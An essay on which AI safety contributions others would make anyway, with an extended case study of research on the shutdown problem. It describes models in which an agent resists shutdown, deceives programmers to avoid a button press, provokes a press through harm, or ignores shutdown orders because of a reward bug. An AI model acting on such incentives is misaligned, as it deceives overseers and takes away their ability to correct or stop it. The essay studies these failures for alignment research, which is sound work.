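# Noticing a problem, stating it precisely and building tools for it: which of these AI safety contributions others are least likely to make

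## Three kinds of contribution and how to judge whether others would have made them

AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse, or because a system pursues something its makers never intended. Much of the work comes before anyone attempts a solution. People have to notice that a certain failure can happen, state exactly what would count as preventing it, and write the software and collect the data that others need to attempt a solution. A researcher has time for only a few of these jobs, and other people would do some of them anyway. Knowing which ones others would do, and how soon, matters a good deal when deciding how to spend that time.

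All three kinds of contribution appear in research on corrigibility, oversight and interpretability. Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to accept or assist correction, including shutdown. It is hard to secure because almost any goal gives a system some reason to keep running. Researchers working on oversight, usually called scalable oversight, look for ways to supervise AI systems on work that the supervisor cannot fully check unaided, such as a very long proof or a million-line program. Interpretability researchers try to explain what a neural network's internal numbers represent and how the network gets from an input to an output.

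### Discovery, formalization and infrastructure

Discovery means noticing and reporting that a problem or phenomenon exists, without yet defining it exactly. Work counts as discovery if it shows that something happens or could happen. Showing that something could happen is enough because people in AI safety worry about systems that nobody has built. An experiment in which a model misbehaves counts, and so does a good argument that a more capable model would misbehave, though readers will reasonably want more evidence before they act on the argument.

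Formalization means stating a problem so exactly that people can agree on whether a proposed answer solves it. European navigators had long known that they could not find their longitude at sea when the British Parliament passed the Longitude Act of 1714. The Act added a threshold by offering its largest prize for a method accurate to within half a degree. But it also required that the method be practicable and useful at sea, which was less exact, and the clockmaker John Harrison spent years arguing with the prize commissioners over whether his timekeeper qualified. Mathematics can remove this kind of ambiguity, and so can a worst-case statement, in which a proposed solution fails if a single plausible situation defeats it.

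Infrastructure is software, trained models, datasets, test environments and benchmarks that others use to work on a problem. The test is whether it makes the next person's work easier, an effect that economists have measured for shared research materials in biology. A powerful tool adds very little infrastructure if others can't use it, as with Antonie van Leeuwenhoek's microscopes. In the seventeenth century he made the first ones good enough to show microorganisms, which he was the first to describe. But he kept his way of making lenses secret, and instruments of the same power became generally available only many years later.

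One paper can easily pass two of the tests. Suppose a team finds that a chatbot changes its answers to factual questions after the user states an opinion, and publishes the finding with the five thousand questions it used. The finding is a discovery, and the question set is infrastructure. If the team adds a rule, say that a model passes when its answer stays the same whatever opinion comes before the question, it has also formalized a narrow version of the problem. The tests therefore apply to each part of a paper, and the results can differ greatly between parts. Any heavy user of chatbots might have noticed the flattery within weeks, but it is much less clear whether anyone else would have written five thousand careful questions.

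### Merton's three patterns

In 1987, the American sociologist Robert K. Merton made nearly the same distinctions for science in general, describing three patterns of scientific practice. By "establishing the phenomenon" he meant that scientists should show that something exists or occurs before they explain why. He observed that everyone accepts this in the abstract but people still depart from it in practice. "Specified ignorance" is the open recognition of something that nobody knows yet and that people need to know before they can learn more. "Strategic research materials" are sites, objects or events that exhibit a phenomenon so clearly and accessibly that people can make progress on problems where they had been stuck. Biology has many, such as the fruit fly in genetics.

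Discovery corresponds to establishing the phenomenon, formalization to specified ignorance, and infrastructure to strategic research materials. The match is close, but some of the differences matter for AI safety.

Merton's rule about phenomena is stricter than the test for discovery, because it requires evidence that the phenomenon occurs. Someone who gives a good argument that future AI systems could resist shutdown has made a discovery in the sense above but has not established a phenomenon in Merton's sense. One could read a fair amount of early writing on AI risk as explaining phenomena that nobody had yet established. That is a weakness, although it is uncomfortable to wait for a phenomenon to occur when it would be a disaster.

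Specified ignorance is less demanding than formalization. Wehling (2021), in *Why Science Does Not Know*, a history of the idea of scientific ignorance, quotes Merton's description of it: "problem-finding as a prelude to problem-solving". Finding a problem does not require a criterion for solving it. A researcher who writes that nobody knows whether large models plan ahead has specified ignorance, but two readers could still disagree about whether a given experiment resolves it. Much of what Merton had in mind falls between discovery and formalization.

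Merton compared four schools of thought in the sociology of deviant behavior and found that each specified its own gaps in knowledge. Wehling also draws a conclusion that Merton did not, which is that specifying is selective and always leaves something unspecified, perhaps because it looks less important, is hard to study with established methods, or would bring less money and prestige. An exact problem statement carries the same risk, because it attracts people to the part of a problem that somebody managed to state exactly, which may not be the part that matters most.

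The third pair fits worst, because Merton's materials display the phenomenon and scientists often find them rather than make them. A small neural network that shows some puzzling behavior in a clean form is strategic research material in his full sense. A software library for running experiments on that network saves time but doesn't display the phenomenon, and quite a lot of what AI safety researchers call infrastructure is like this.

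Merton used the notion of strategic material long before 1987. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, applied it to the historical record of scientists who found the same thing independently. He thought this record was an unusually good place to see how science works. It is also the natural place to look when asking who else would have done a piece of work.

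### What multiple discoveries can establish

Counterfactual delay is how much later the same contribution, or a good substitute, would have come from someone else. It has little to do with who published first, since a scientist who publishes a week before a rival gets the credit but speeds the field up by only a week. Substitutes count because other people seldom produce the same paper. They produce something that does roughly the same job, with a different name, notation and mistakes.

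The case for expecting short delays is old. In 1922 the sociologists William F. Ogburn and Dorothy S. Thomas listed about 150 discoveries and inventions that people had made independently of one another. As Merton stated the hypothesis, discoveries become virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are working on the problem. He added that the history of the hypothesis confirms it, because many people had arrived at the same idea, including Macaulay, Comte, Engels and Einstein.

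Merton went further than the list. The essay *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his 1961 claim that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", including those that look like the work of one person. On this view, what needs explaining is why some discoveries, which he called singletons, were made by only one person. One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, many of whose results stayed unknown after his death until other scientists rediscovered them. John Hedley Brooke, a historian of science, counts scientists' concern for priority among the more plausible arguments for the view. Scientists who hurry to publish act as though someone else is close to the same discovery, as Alfred Russel Wallace was to Charles Darwin's. A singleton may therefore be a discovery that others would have made if the first person had not published it.

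Scientists' hurry seems to be weaker evidence than Cavendish's unpublished results. It shows what scientists believe about their rivals, and they may believe it because the penalty for coming second is so high. Cavendish's case is closer to an experiment, since he didn't publish his discoveries and others still made them.

The limits Merton put on the word "inevitable" are more useful than the claim itself. Historians know who made a discovery, but they usually don't know how many other people worked on the same problem and failed. Merton therefore concluded that nobody could say how many scientists, and of what ability, would make a solution likely within a given period. He was writing partly against funding agencies that wanted to eliminate "wasteful duplication". He warned that if an agency cuts the number of people on a hard problem to one or two, the discovery may stop being inevitable,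 at least for a while.

Some invented numbers illustrate his point. Suppose one researcher working alone would need twenty years on average to solve a problem, with the same chance of success every year, and that all researchers are equally able and work independently. Then *n* researchers need 20/*n* years on average. If one of forty researchers solves the problem, the other thirty-nine would have needed about six more months, whereas if one of three solves it, the other two would have needed another ten years. Research accumulates, so the two would probably take less time than that. Even so, the same person's success brings the solution forward by months in a crowded field and by years in a nearly empty one.

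However, when a field lacks a tool or a theory, adding people shortens the delay only if some of them build what is missing. *Classics in Historiography of Science* retells Merton's account of the longitude problem, in which practical need drew a great deal of scientific attention to the motion of the Moon. Even so, nobody could give the problem a Newtonian treatment until Newton's *Principia* supplied the theory, and after that the accuracy of astronomical measurements limited progress.

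Individual talent also matters. Merton argued that others would eventually rediscover what a scientific genius had found, but that it would take a considerable number of them, of varying talent, to do so. In the arithmetic above, such a person counts as ten or twenty researchers. How much later others would make the same discovery depends on how many ordinary researchers remain, and so on how crowded the field is.

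A discovery also has to reach people before it can have any effect, and many do not. Merton compared these to signals lost in noise, which somebody then has to send again. Several independent announcements of a result are more likely to be noticed than a single one. The second person to state a problem may therefore contribute a good deal if nobody listened to the first.

### Discoveries that nobody else was near

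In 2024 John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, took up the opposite of Merton's problem. He asked in an online discussion for examples of discoveries that nobody else was anywhere close to making. Lists of multiple discoveries are easy to find, he said, but a researcher who wants to change what happens should study these cases instead. He tentatively suggested Claude Shannon's information theory, special relativity, penicillin and Louis Pasteur's germ theory of disease. The closest work before Shannon's that Wentworth knew of was some twenty years older, lacked the core ideas, and had not brought anyone much closer to them in the years between.

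Special relativity may not have depended on Einstein. He later judged that it had been ripe for discovery in 1905, since Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré already had much of what it needed. General relativity is a stronger example of a contribution others were unlikely to make, because the few people who came close to it had been following Einstein's own work.

The most important objection in the discussion concerned Gregor Mendel, who published his laws of inheritance in 1866. Hardly anyone noticed, and around 1900 several scientists rediscovered them. There is unusually good evidence that his discovery was more than thirty years ahead of its time, because biology proceeded almost as if he had never published. But the same neglect means that he may have changed very little, since by the time biologists were ready to use his laws, they were also able to find them on their own.

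Taken further, the objection implies that no discovery both has a large effect and comes long before someone else would have made it. If a field takes up a discovery at once, as engineers took up Shannon's, perhaps the field was ready and someone else would have made it soon. If the field ignores it, the discoverer was far ahead but had no effect.

A field can be ready to use a good idea without being close to having it, because understanding an idea is much easier than coming up with it. The clearest evidence would be a result that disappeared for decades and that people valued as soon as they found it. Évariste Galois comes fairly close. He died in 1832, and his work on equations, which helped start the mathematical theory of groups, was not printed until 1846. Others studied permutations in those years but seem not to have reached his main ideas. Uptake followed within a decade of publication,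 and by 1854 Arthur Cayley had published a definition of a group. Such cases are rare, though. As with Mendel, a contribution should be dated from when people begin to use it, because the publication date can be badly misleading.

### A simple calculation

These considerations fit into one line of arithmetic:

value = counterfactual delay × yearly benefit to users + lasting gap in quality

The yearly benefit is what users gain in each year that they would otherwise have gone without the contribution. The lasting gap in quality accounts for an eventual substitute that is permanently better or worse. A convenient unit is the researcher-year, the work of one researcher for one year.

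The first of two hypothetical contributions is an exact statement of a problem that twenty researchers work on full time. Without its author, the statement would have appeared two years later. The second is a software library that saves two hundred researchers a tenth of their time. Without its author, someone else would have released a comparable library six months later. The last row of the table changes only the delay for the library.

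| Contribution (invented figures) | Users | Share of their working time | Benefit per year | Delay | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem statement | 20 | all | 20 researcher-years | 2 years | 40 researcher-years |
| Software library | 200 | one tenth | 20 researcher-years | 6 months | 10 researcher-years |
| The same library, with a later substitute | 200 | one tenth | 20 researcher-years | 2 years | 40 researcher-years |

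The statement and the library bring the same benefit per year, so the difference between 40 and 10 comes entirely from the delay. If the library's delay were also two years, it would be worth as much as the statement. Formalization is not inherently more valuable than infrastructure. Anyone who prefers one to the other because of delay is making a factual claim about how quickly substitutes appear, and that claim could be wrong in any particular case.

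The figure for the statement is also generous, because it counts everything that twenty researchers do on the problem as a gain, as though they would otherwise have done nothing. If they would have done other work three quarters as valuable, the gain falls to five researcher-years per year, and the statement is worth 10 researcher-years, the same as the library with the six-month delay. The library's figure doesn't need this correction, because it measures time that the library frees. The correction is easy to forget because a problem that occupies many people looks important whether or not they could have spent their time better.

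A difference in quality can matter more than a delay. Suppose the substitute library arrives after six months but leaves its two hundred users 2 percent slower for the next five years. The slowdown loses another 20 researcher-years, twice as many as the delay. Sometimes the substitute would have been better, but a clumsy first version becomes the standard because everyone has already built on it, and the field would have done better to wait. A problem statement can do similar harm by sending people after the wrong part of the problem, which is another form of Wehling's worry about selective specification.

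The formula may also underestimate a contribution's value. One participant in the 2024 discussion imagined that important discoveries have to come in a fixed order, one each year. Making next year's discovery now would then bring every later one forward by a year, and the gain would recur annually for as long as the sequence lasts. If research worked like that, the earliest steps would be worth far more than the number of their direct users suggests, and noticing a problem is often the first step. But the year gained is lost if later steps have to wait for something else, such as cheaper computing or better models.

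### Where the evidence comes from

Nobody can rerun the history of a field without one of its members, so estimates of delay rest on indirect evidence. The dates of first statements show who was early but not who was close behind, because people usually drop similar work once someone else publishes, and leave no paper of their own. Another participant in the 2024 discussion wrote a rough draft in 2016 about how fast alien civilizations might expand, but never finished it because the result did not seem significant enough to him. Robin Hanson and colleagues submitted a much fuller treatment in 2021. Most such drafts never come to light, so estimates of delay based on the published record tend to be too long.

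Independent restatements are better evidence. If a second group states the same problem eighteen months later without having seen the first statement, then without the first group the problem would have gone unstated for at most about eighteen months longer. But independence is hard to establish. John von Neumann found Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem on his own, but only after learning of the first theorem from Gödel. This is strong evidence about how soon others would have found the second theorem, but not about how soon they would have found the first. In a field where people read one another's drafts and blog posts, many restatements that seem independent may also have drawn on the first group's earlier work.

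Citations help to distinguish derived work from independent discoveries. Eugene Garfield, who created the Science Citation Index, sent Merton some of his work in 1962, and Merton replied that such materials "should be a rich source for the sociologist of science" (reprinted in Garfield, 2004). If a later paper cites an earlier one for the problem itself, the later paper probably derives from the earlier one. A missing citation is weaker evidence of independence, since authors forget sources, or hear an idea in conversation and never learn where it came from. Citations also work less well for infrastructure than for ideas, because people often use software without citing it. For a software library, the number of downloads, or of other programs that depend on it, is often more informative.

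Finally, we can look at who did the follow-up work. The yearly benefit is clearly above zero when strangers take up a problem statement or a dataset within months, and probably small when only the original authors ever return to it, however original the work was. Quick uptake is more ambiguous as evidence about delay, because it may mean that many people had been waiting for something they could not have produced themselves, or that several of them were halfway to producing it. Checking what they worked on in the year or two before usually helps to distinguish these cases.

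## Corrigibility: the shutdown problem as mathematics

People worried about switching off intelligent machines more than sixty years before anyone stated exactly what would make it hard. We can work out fairly well from the later papers' citations and acknowledgements which of them came from the same source and which might have appeared anyway.

### Early warnings

In a 1951 BBC radio lecture, the British mathematician Alan Turing imagined machines that think more intelligently than people. He said we might keep them subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", but that we should still feel greatly humbled as a species. Turing had noticed that people might one day need an off switch, though he seems to have assumed that it would work. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a paper on shutdown, quotes the passage at the start.

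In a 1960 article in *Science*, Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned about machines that act so fast that nobody can step in before the action is complete. He wrote that we had better be quite sure that the purpose we put into such a machine is the one we really want. He did not suggest that the machine would have a reason to resist being stopped.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave that reason in 2008. A machine can't achieve its goal while it is off, so it has a reason to stay on even if nobody programmed it to value its own survival. It also has a reason to keep its goal from changing, because a machine with a new goal will stop pursuing the old one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, made a related argument the same year, but the two men wrote for much the same small community, so their arguments may not have been independent.

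Turing's and Wiener's remarks seem to have led to little research on shutdown. The 2015 paper that set out the problem mathematically cites Omohundro and Yudkowsky but not Turing or Wiener. Technical work began two years after Omohundro's paper, when Stuart Armstrong, of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, wrote a report on how to make an agent indifferent to an event such as its own shutdown. As late as 2015, according to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, some people still said that an AI system would have no reason to resist shutdown unless someone explicitly programmed it to preserve itself.

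### The 2015 paper

In October 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, released a paper by its researchers Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Yudkowsky, with Armstrong. MIRI described corrigibility as "a new problem area" in its *New paper* announcement. Soares presented the work at a workshop in Austin, Texas, in January 2015.

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues consider agents that maximize expected utility. A utility function gives every outcome a number, and the agent takes the action with the highest average number, weighting each outcome by its probability. In their model, the agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again after seeing which they did. Its options for the second action include shutting down.

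The programmers start with two utility functions. The normal one is a first attempt at writing down what they want, and it may contain mistakes, which is why they want a button. The shutdown one rewards the agent for shutting down. The problem is to combine them into a single function so that the agent meets five requirements:

1. It shuts down if the programmers press the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent them from pressing it.
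3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to cause someone else to.
4. It has an incentive to build other agents, including its own successors, only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it maximizes the normal utility function.

The obvious method is to use the normal function when nobody presses the button and the shutdown function when somebody does. The programmers then have to decide how large the payoff for shutting down should be, and that choice matters a great deal.

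Suppose that the agent's default action is worth 10 if nobody presses the button, and that the programmers will press it with probability 0.5. The agent could also deceive them about a fault. Deception takes some effort, so this action is worth only 9, but it lowers the probability of a press to 0.1. If *c* is the payoff for shutting down, the averages are:

default: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × *c* = 5 + 0.5*c*

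deceive: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × *c* = 8.1 + 0.1*c*

Deception has the higher average whenever *c* is below 7.75. Theorem 1 generalizes this to any manipulative action of this kind, showing that there is a threshold for *c* below which the agent prefers the action to the default. Theorem 2 covers the opposite case, where the action makes a press more likely and the agent prefers it when *c* is above a threshold. Suppose the agent could alarm the programmers with an action that is worth 9 and raises the probability of a press to 0.9. That action averages 0.9 + 0.9*c*, which beats the default whenever *c* is above 10.25. Soares and colleagues point out that such an agent might do intentional harm to make someone press the button.

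| Payoff for shutting down | Default | Deceive | Alarm | The agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5 | 8.6 | 5.4 | deceive |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 | default |
| 12 | 11 | 9.3 | 11.7 | alarm |

Any payoff between 7.75 and 10.25 is safe here, but the safe range shrinks as the agent loses less by manipulating the programmers. If it loses only 0.1 instead of 1 by deceiving or alarming them, the range runs from 9.775 to 10.025. A more capable agent will presumably find methods that lose it even less, until only a payoff of exactly 10 is safe.

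The programmers would then have to know that number in advance, and it would have to stay the same. Suppose they set the payoff at 10 and the agent later finds an opportunity that raises the value of its default action to 20. The default now averages 15, while deception averages 18.1 after a penalty of 1, so the opportunity gives a previously safe agent a reason to deceive.

Armstrong's technique, utility indifference, corrects the payoff as circumstances change. For each first action, the agent receives an adjustment on shutdown equal to

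(normal utility it would expect if nobody pressed the button) − (shutdown utility it would expect if somebody did)

In the original example, the default action is then worth 10 whether or not anyone presses the button, and deception is worth 9 either way, so the agent gains nothing by changing the probability of a press. Soares and colleagues proved that such an agent shuts down when told to and will never give up even a little utility to make a press more or less likely.

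The agent also violates the fourth requirement, because it won't make even a small effort to ensure that other machines obey the button. Suppose it writes software to run the heavy machinery on a building site. If making the machinery stop on command takes any extra effort, the agent skips it, however low a value the shutdown function assigns to runaway machinery, because the adjustment compensates for the loss exactly.

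The agent also has a reason to arrange its own shutdown after bad news. Suppose it will receive 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the coin is worth 5. But the agent could first build a small arm that presses the button on tails. It evaluates each action by averaging over the cases in which nobody presses the button. With the arm in place, the coin always lands heads in those cases, so building the arm is worth 10. An agent that couldn't reach its button might commit itself to doing something destructive whenever it was unlucky, so that the programmers would press the button for it. Armstrong's version of the technique avoids the problem with the arm, but the agent then acts as if it had false beliefs and takes bad gambles.

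Soares and colleagues left the problem open. They emphasized that they did not expect to attach these shutdown buttons to real agents and were studying shutdown as a small model of correction in general. They also thought the eventual framework would probably look nothing like theirs.

The paper is only partly successful as a formalization. One bad scenario, such as the coin, is enough to prove within its model that a proposal fails, but the model is not exact enough for everyone to agree that a proposal succeeds. The fourth and fifth requirements conflict, since an agent that puts effort into keeping its successors obedient has less left for its normal goal, and the paper leaves open how much effort it should put in. The paper also has no definition of shutting down for an agent that is halfway through constructing a building.

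### The off-switch game and its critic

Soares and colleagues had considered and dismissed the idea of making an agent uncertain about its own utility function. Their example was an agent that tries to maximize people's inner satisfaction and is unsure what produces it. It would study whether opiates or stimulants work better and would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, based their model on a slightly different kind of uncertainty. In the off-switch game, a robot tries to maximize a human's utility without knowing exactly what that is. It can carry out an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

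Suppose the action has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. Acting immediately averages 2 and switching off gives 0. Waiting for the human to decide averages 6, because a rational human will stop the action whenever it is harmful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a rational human the robot never does better by bypassing the switch, and does strictly worse if it thinks the action could turn out either way. A robot that disables the switch loses the useful information that the human's decision would have given it.

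The result weakens as the human becomes less reliable. In the example, if the human chooses correctly only 60 percent of the time, waiting averages 2, no better than acting immediately. Below 60 percent, the robot does better by ignoring the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a case where ignoring the human is right: a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. They also found that programmers can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that is more uncertain than its evidence warrants is less useful.

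*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) showed that this argument can fail if the robot has a bug. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the general framework behind the off-switch game. In Carey's example, one action is worth 2 to the human in half of all cases and −50 in the other half. With probability 0.1, the robot's reward function has a sign error, so that it computes +54 where the true value is −50. The faulty robot goes ahead whatever the human orders, because every possibility it considers looks good. The human therefore loses 50 units in 5 percent of cases, or 2.5 on average, while the most anyone can gain from the game is 2.

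A shutdown order doesn't help, because the faulty robot ignores it too. If the programmers hard-code obedience to the order, the human can earn 0.9 on average, but only until the robot finds a way to avoid the situations in which the order works. Carey concluded that if the programmers have made a serious mistake, the Berkeley theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button". He wanted a small shutdown module, simple enough for people to verify, that would work even if much of the rest of the system was wrong.

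### Thornley's appeal to decision theorists

In late 2022 a project called AI Alignment Awards announced a contest on the shutdown problem, with the 2015 paper as its starting point. It also ran a second contest, on goal misgeneralization. *Announcing AI Alignment Awards* says the organizers knew of only a handful of serious attempts at these problems. They aimed the contests mainly at people who had never worked on AI alignment. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, recommended $75,000 for the shutdown contest. The two contests drew 118 entries, according to *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest*, and Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at Oxford, won the largest prize, $16,000.

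Thornley published the two theorems from his entry, along with a third, in a philosophy journal. Decision theorists usually study how people choose or how rational people would choose. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asked them to study how we want artificial agents to choose. He expected a solution to consist of conditions on an agent's preferences, a proof that these conditions keep it shutdownable, and a method of training agents to satisfy them. Philosophers have experience with such conditions and proofs, and could work with engineers on the training.

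His theorems are more general than the 2015 ones because they don't assume that the agent maximizes expected utility. According to the First Theorem, if an agent meets six fairly weak conditions and prefers the button to stay unpressed, it will try to prevent a press whenever it can. If it prefers a press, it will try to cause one. One condition is that the agent cares about tampering with the button only because of its consequences.

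The Second Theorem is about how often an agent will have such a preference. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long run, which gives 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. Suppose the agent is indifferent between five facts in a short run and three in a long run. It prefers four facts in a long run to three, so it must also prefer four in a long run to five in a short one. By this reasoning it can be indifferent in at most 6 of the 36 pairs, so in at least 30 it has a preference about when the shutdown comes.

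The Third Theorem shows that patient agents will make sacrifices now to get the shutdown outcome they prefer. For example, an agent that would rather find 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today will give up today's 50 to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from finding the 101. Making the agent less patient reduces how much it will sacrifice, but also makes it less useful.

Any shutdownable agent must violate at least one of the conditions, so Thornley recommends examining them one at a time. He favors dropping completeness, the condition that an agent either prefers one of any two options or is exactly indifferent between them. An agent with incomplete preferences may have no preference between a short run and a long one, even after someone slightly improves one of them. He and others have since trained small agents on this principle.

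Another contest winner, Maximilian Snyder, proved that two attractive conditions conflict. If two actions carry the same probability of shutdown, the agent should prefer the one with the higher average payoff. And if one action pays more than another both with a shutdown and without one, the agent should prefer it, so that it never pays to change the probability of shutdown. These invented figures show how the conflict arises:

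| Action | Probability of shutdown | Payoff with shutdown | Payoff without | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | 6 | 1.5 |
| B | 0.1 | 0 | 5 | 4.5 |
| C | 0.1 | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 0.9 | 10 | 0 | 9 |

The agent prefers A to B because A has the higher payoff in both cases. It prefers B to C because they have the same probability of shutdown and B has the higher average payoff. It prefers C to D for the first reason and D to A for the second, so its preferences are circular. Soares, who judged the entries, expected the result to be useful for analyzing proposals, since one can ask which condition each proposal gives up.

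### Nayebi's ranked objectives

Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, released *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* in July 2025 and published a workshop version early in 2026. Nayebi restates the five requirements of 2015 and proves that no agent that maximizes a single stream of reward can meet all of them in every environment of a certain class. In these environments, shutdown gives no reward, the agent can replace its own reward with a larger one, and some disasters are mistakenly given a positive reward.

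He avoids this result by giving the agent five separate objectives, weighted in order of importance: deferring to the human, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. The weights have to be far enough apart. Suppose they are 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1, and the task score ranges from −1 to 1. Acting without approval loses the agent 14 points on deference. The most it could gain is 8 on truthfulness, 3 on irreversible effects and 2 on the task, a total of 13, so it waits for approval.

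Nayebi proved that an agent with suitable weights meets the requirements in a one-round off-switch game, and he extended the guarantee to many rounds and to agents that create other agents. The agent waits almost by construction, because its most heavily weighted objective rewards waiting. The theorems about imperfect learning matter more for real systems. In the one-round game, the probability of a safety failure is at most proportional to the errors in the learned objectives and in planning, so safety in practice depends on how small developers can make those errors. Nayebi also proved that no general procedure can determine whether an agent will stay corrigible after an attacker has modified it.

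Nayebi describes this as the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) had already addressed the same five requirements and offered a method with proofs. Its author, commenting on the contest announcement, considered the technical problem mostly solved and complained that the 2015 paper had "launched the myth that corrigibility is super-hard". Carey came to doubt that corrigibility was the right target. In a comment on the results posted in Akash's *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* (2023), he recommended aiming for "shutdown instructability" instead, which places demands on the human as well as the agent. Such disagreement is to be expected when a problem statement can be used to rule out solutions but not to confirm that one is correct.

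### Who would have stated it anyway

Of the later statements, only the off-switch game has a fair claim to independence from the 2015 paper.

| Later work | Connection with the 2015 paper | Independent? |
|---|---|---|
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2016 | no authors in common, but they cite it and compare their model with it | partly |
| Carey, 2017 | MIRI supported the research, and Soares commented on a draft | no |
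| *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, 2019 | starts from the five requirements | no |
| Thornley, 2024 | wrote for a contest about the paper, which Soares helped to judge | no |
| Nayebi, 2026 | starts from the five requirements and the off-switch game | no |

The Berkeley researchers knew the 2015 paper and called their model similar in spirit. But they based the model's structure on their own earlier work on robots that learn what people want, and their motivation came from Turing, Omohundro and a public argument in 2015 about whether machines would resist being turned off. They would probably have written something like the off-switch game without the 2015 paper. The game appeared about two years after the MIRI release, so two years is a reasonable guess at how long the field would otherwise have waited for some mathematical model of shutdown.

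It is harder to estimate how long others would have taken to state the five requirements. Everyone who used them got them from Soares and colleagues, but that is weak evidence that nobody else would have written them, since there is little reason to write a second list once one exists. The most likely alternative source was Armstrong, who had been working on indifference since 2010 and had his own paper at the same 2015 workshop. His technique would still have been available without the three MIRI researchers. The proofs of how it fails might have taken longer, since people are usually slower to look for flaws in their own proposals.

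The off-switch game would also have been an incomplete substitute. It has a single decision and no successors, so it doesn't cover the fourth requirement. Its main theorem assumes that the robot's uncertainty is correct, a weakness Carey found by checking value-learning systems against the 2015 list.

### Thorstad's criticism

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (June 2026), the philosopher David Thorstad questions how much these results tell us about catastrophic risk. People often say that we could just turn off a dangerous AI system, and others answer by citing the shutdown problem. Thorstad argues that no one has established the narrower claim this answer requires, which is that it is difficult to design a competent agent that shuts down on request, and doesn't try to prevent the request, when its actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe. He drops the requirement that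 an agent not cause its own shutdown, because an agent about to do something terrible perhaps should shut itself down.

Thorstad begins with Omohundro's kind of argument, that staying on helps with almost any single goal. He replies that an agent may have many goals, and some of them, such as respecting people's wishes, may conflict with staying on. A catastrophe would also defeat many goals. The conclusion that agents would resist shutdown even then depends on assumptions about what they value and how much. Thorstad also thinks that experiments in which language models resisted shutdown do not settle the question, because the leading one involved no serious harm and clearer instructions eliminated the resistance in three leading models.

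Thorstad objects to Thornley's First Theorem with an example about his dog. The dog would rather eat something it has found on a walk, but when he tells it to drop the thing, its preference changes and it does. Thornley's model contains no request, and Thorstad argues that adding one makes a difference in two ways. An urgent request to shut down is evidence that something is badly wrong, so an agent that cares about the consequences may now expect shutdown to be better. And an agent that cares about people's wishes will no longer be indifferent to tampering with the button, because tampering after a request means defying someone. One of the theorem's six conditions is then false, so the theorem doesn't apply.

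Thornley argued that we can't count on training an agent to always do what we want. Thorstad accepts this but thinks an agent could fall well short of that standard and still stop when people emphatically warn it of a catastrophe. He compares such an agent to his dog, which sometimes disobeys him but isn't going to eat him.

He also examines a 2023 result by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar about agents in situations they did not encounter in training. They assumed that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that would have led to the best behavior during training. Every such function that favors shutdown in a new situation can be turned into others that favor carrying on, by swapping the reward for being off with the reward for some state the agent can keep returning to. As the number of such states grows, the share of agents that accept shutdown approaches zero. Thorstad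 rejects the assumption because modern systems learn general concepts. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one.

Thorstad also complains about lost usefulness. Thornley and others have designed agents that have no preference between runs of different lengths and choose at random between a short run and a long one. Suppose the short run offers one coin and the long run offers a hundred. An ordinary agent takes the long run and gets a hundred coins, while an agent that picks each run half the time averages 50.5. Both agents get full marks on the designers' own measure of usefulness, because it compares each run only with the best possible run of the same length. The designers acknowledge that this differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. Thorstad calls the loss a safety tax and doubts that it is worth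 accepting until we know how much shutdown resistance there is.

Some earlier papers contain a partial reply. Thorstad relies on the reasoning of the off-switch game when he says that a request should change what the agent expects, but Carey had already shown that an agent with the wrong reward function can learn nothing useful from a request. People want a shutdown button mainly for agents like that, and an agent that understands a warning and cares about it needs one least. Thornley also warned that an aversion to tampering might be too narrow, or too weak to withstand an unusually good opportunity.

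But these replies show only that a badly faulty agent might refuse. Thorstad asks how likely anyone is to build an agent that is both so faulty and so capable, and the theorems can't establish that. He is right that they support a prediction of catastrophe less strongly than people sometimes suggest. His criticism is much weaker when applied to the theorems as a guide to design, which is mainly how Soares and colleagues and Thornley offered them. The objection about lost usefulness is also fair, although it applies to one family of solutions, and Thornley had himself warned that agents become less useful as they become easier to shut down.

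### What the early statement was worth

The 2015 paper probably added little value just by appearing early. If it brought a mathematical model of shutdown forward by two years, that value depends on what people did with the model in those years, and few people did anything. Koen Holtman, who wrote *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, still thought in 2022 that almost nobody was working on corrigibility. A generous guess is that the equivalent of three full-time researchers used the paper in 2015 and 2016, which makes six researcher-years before subtracting the value of whatever else they would have done.

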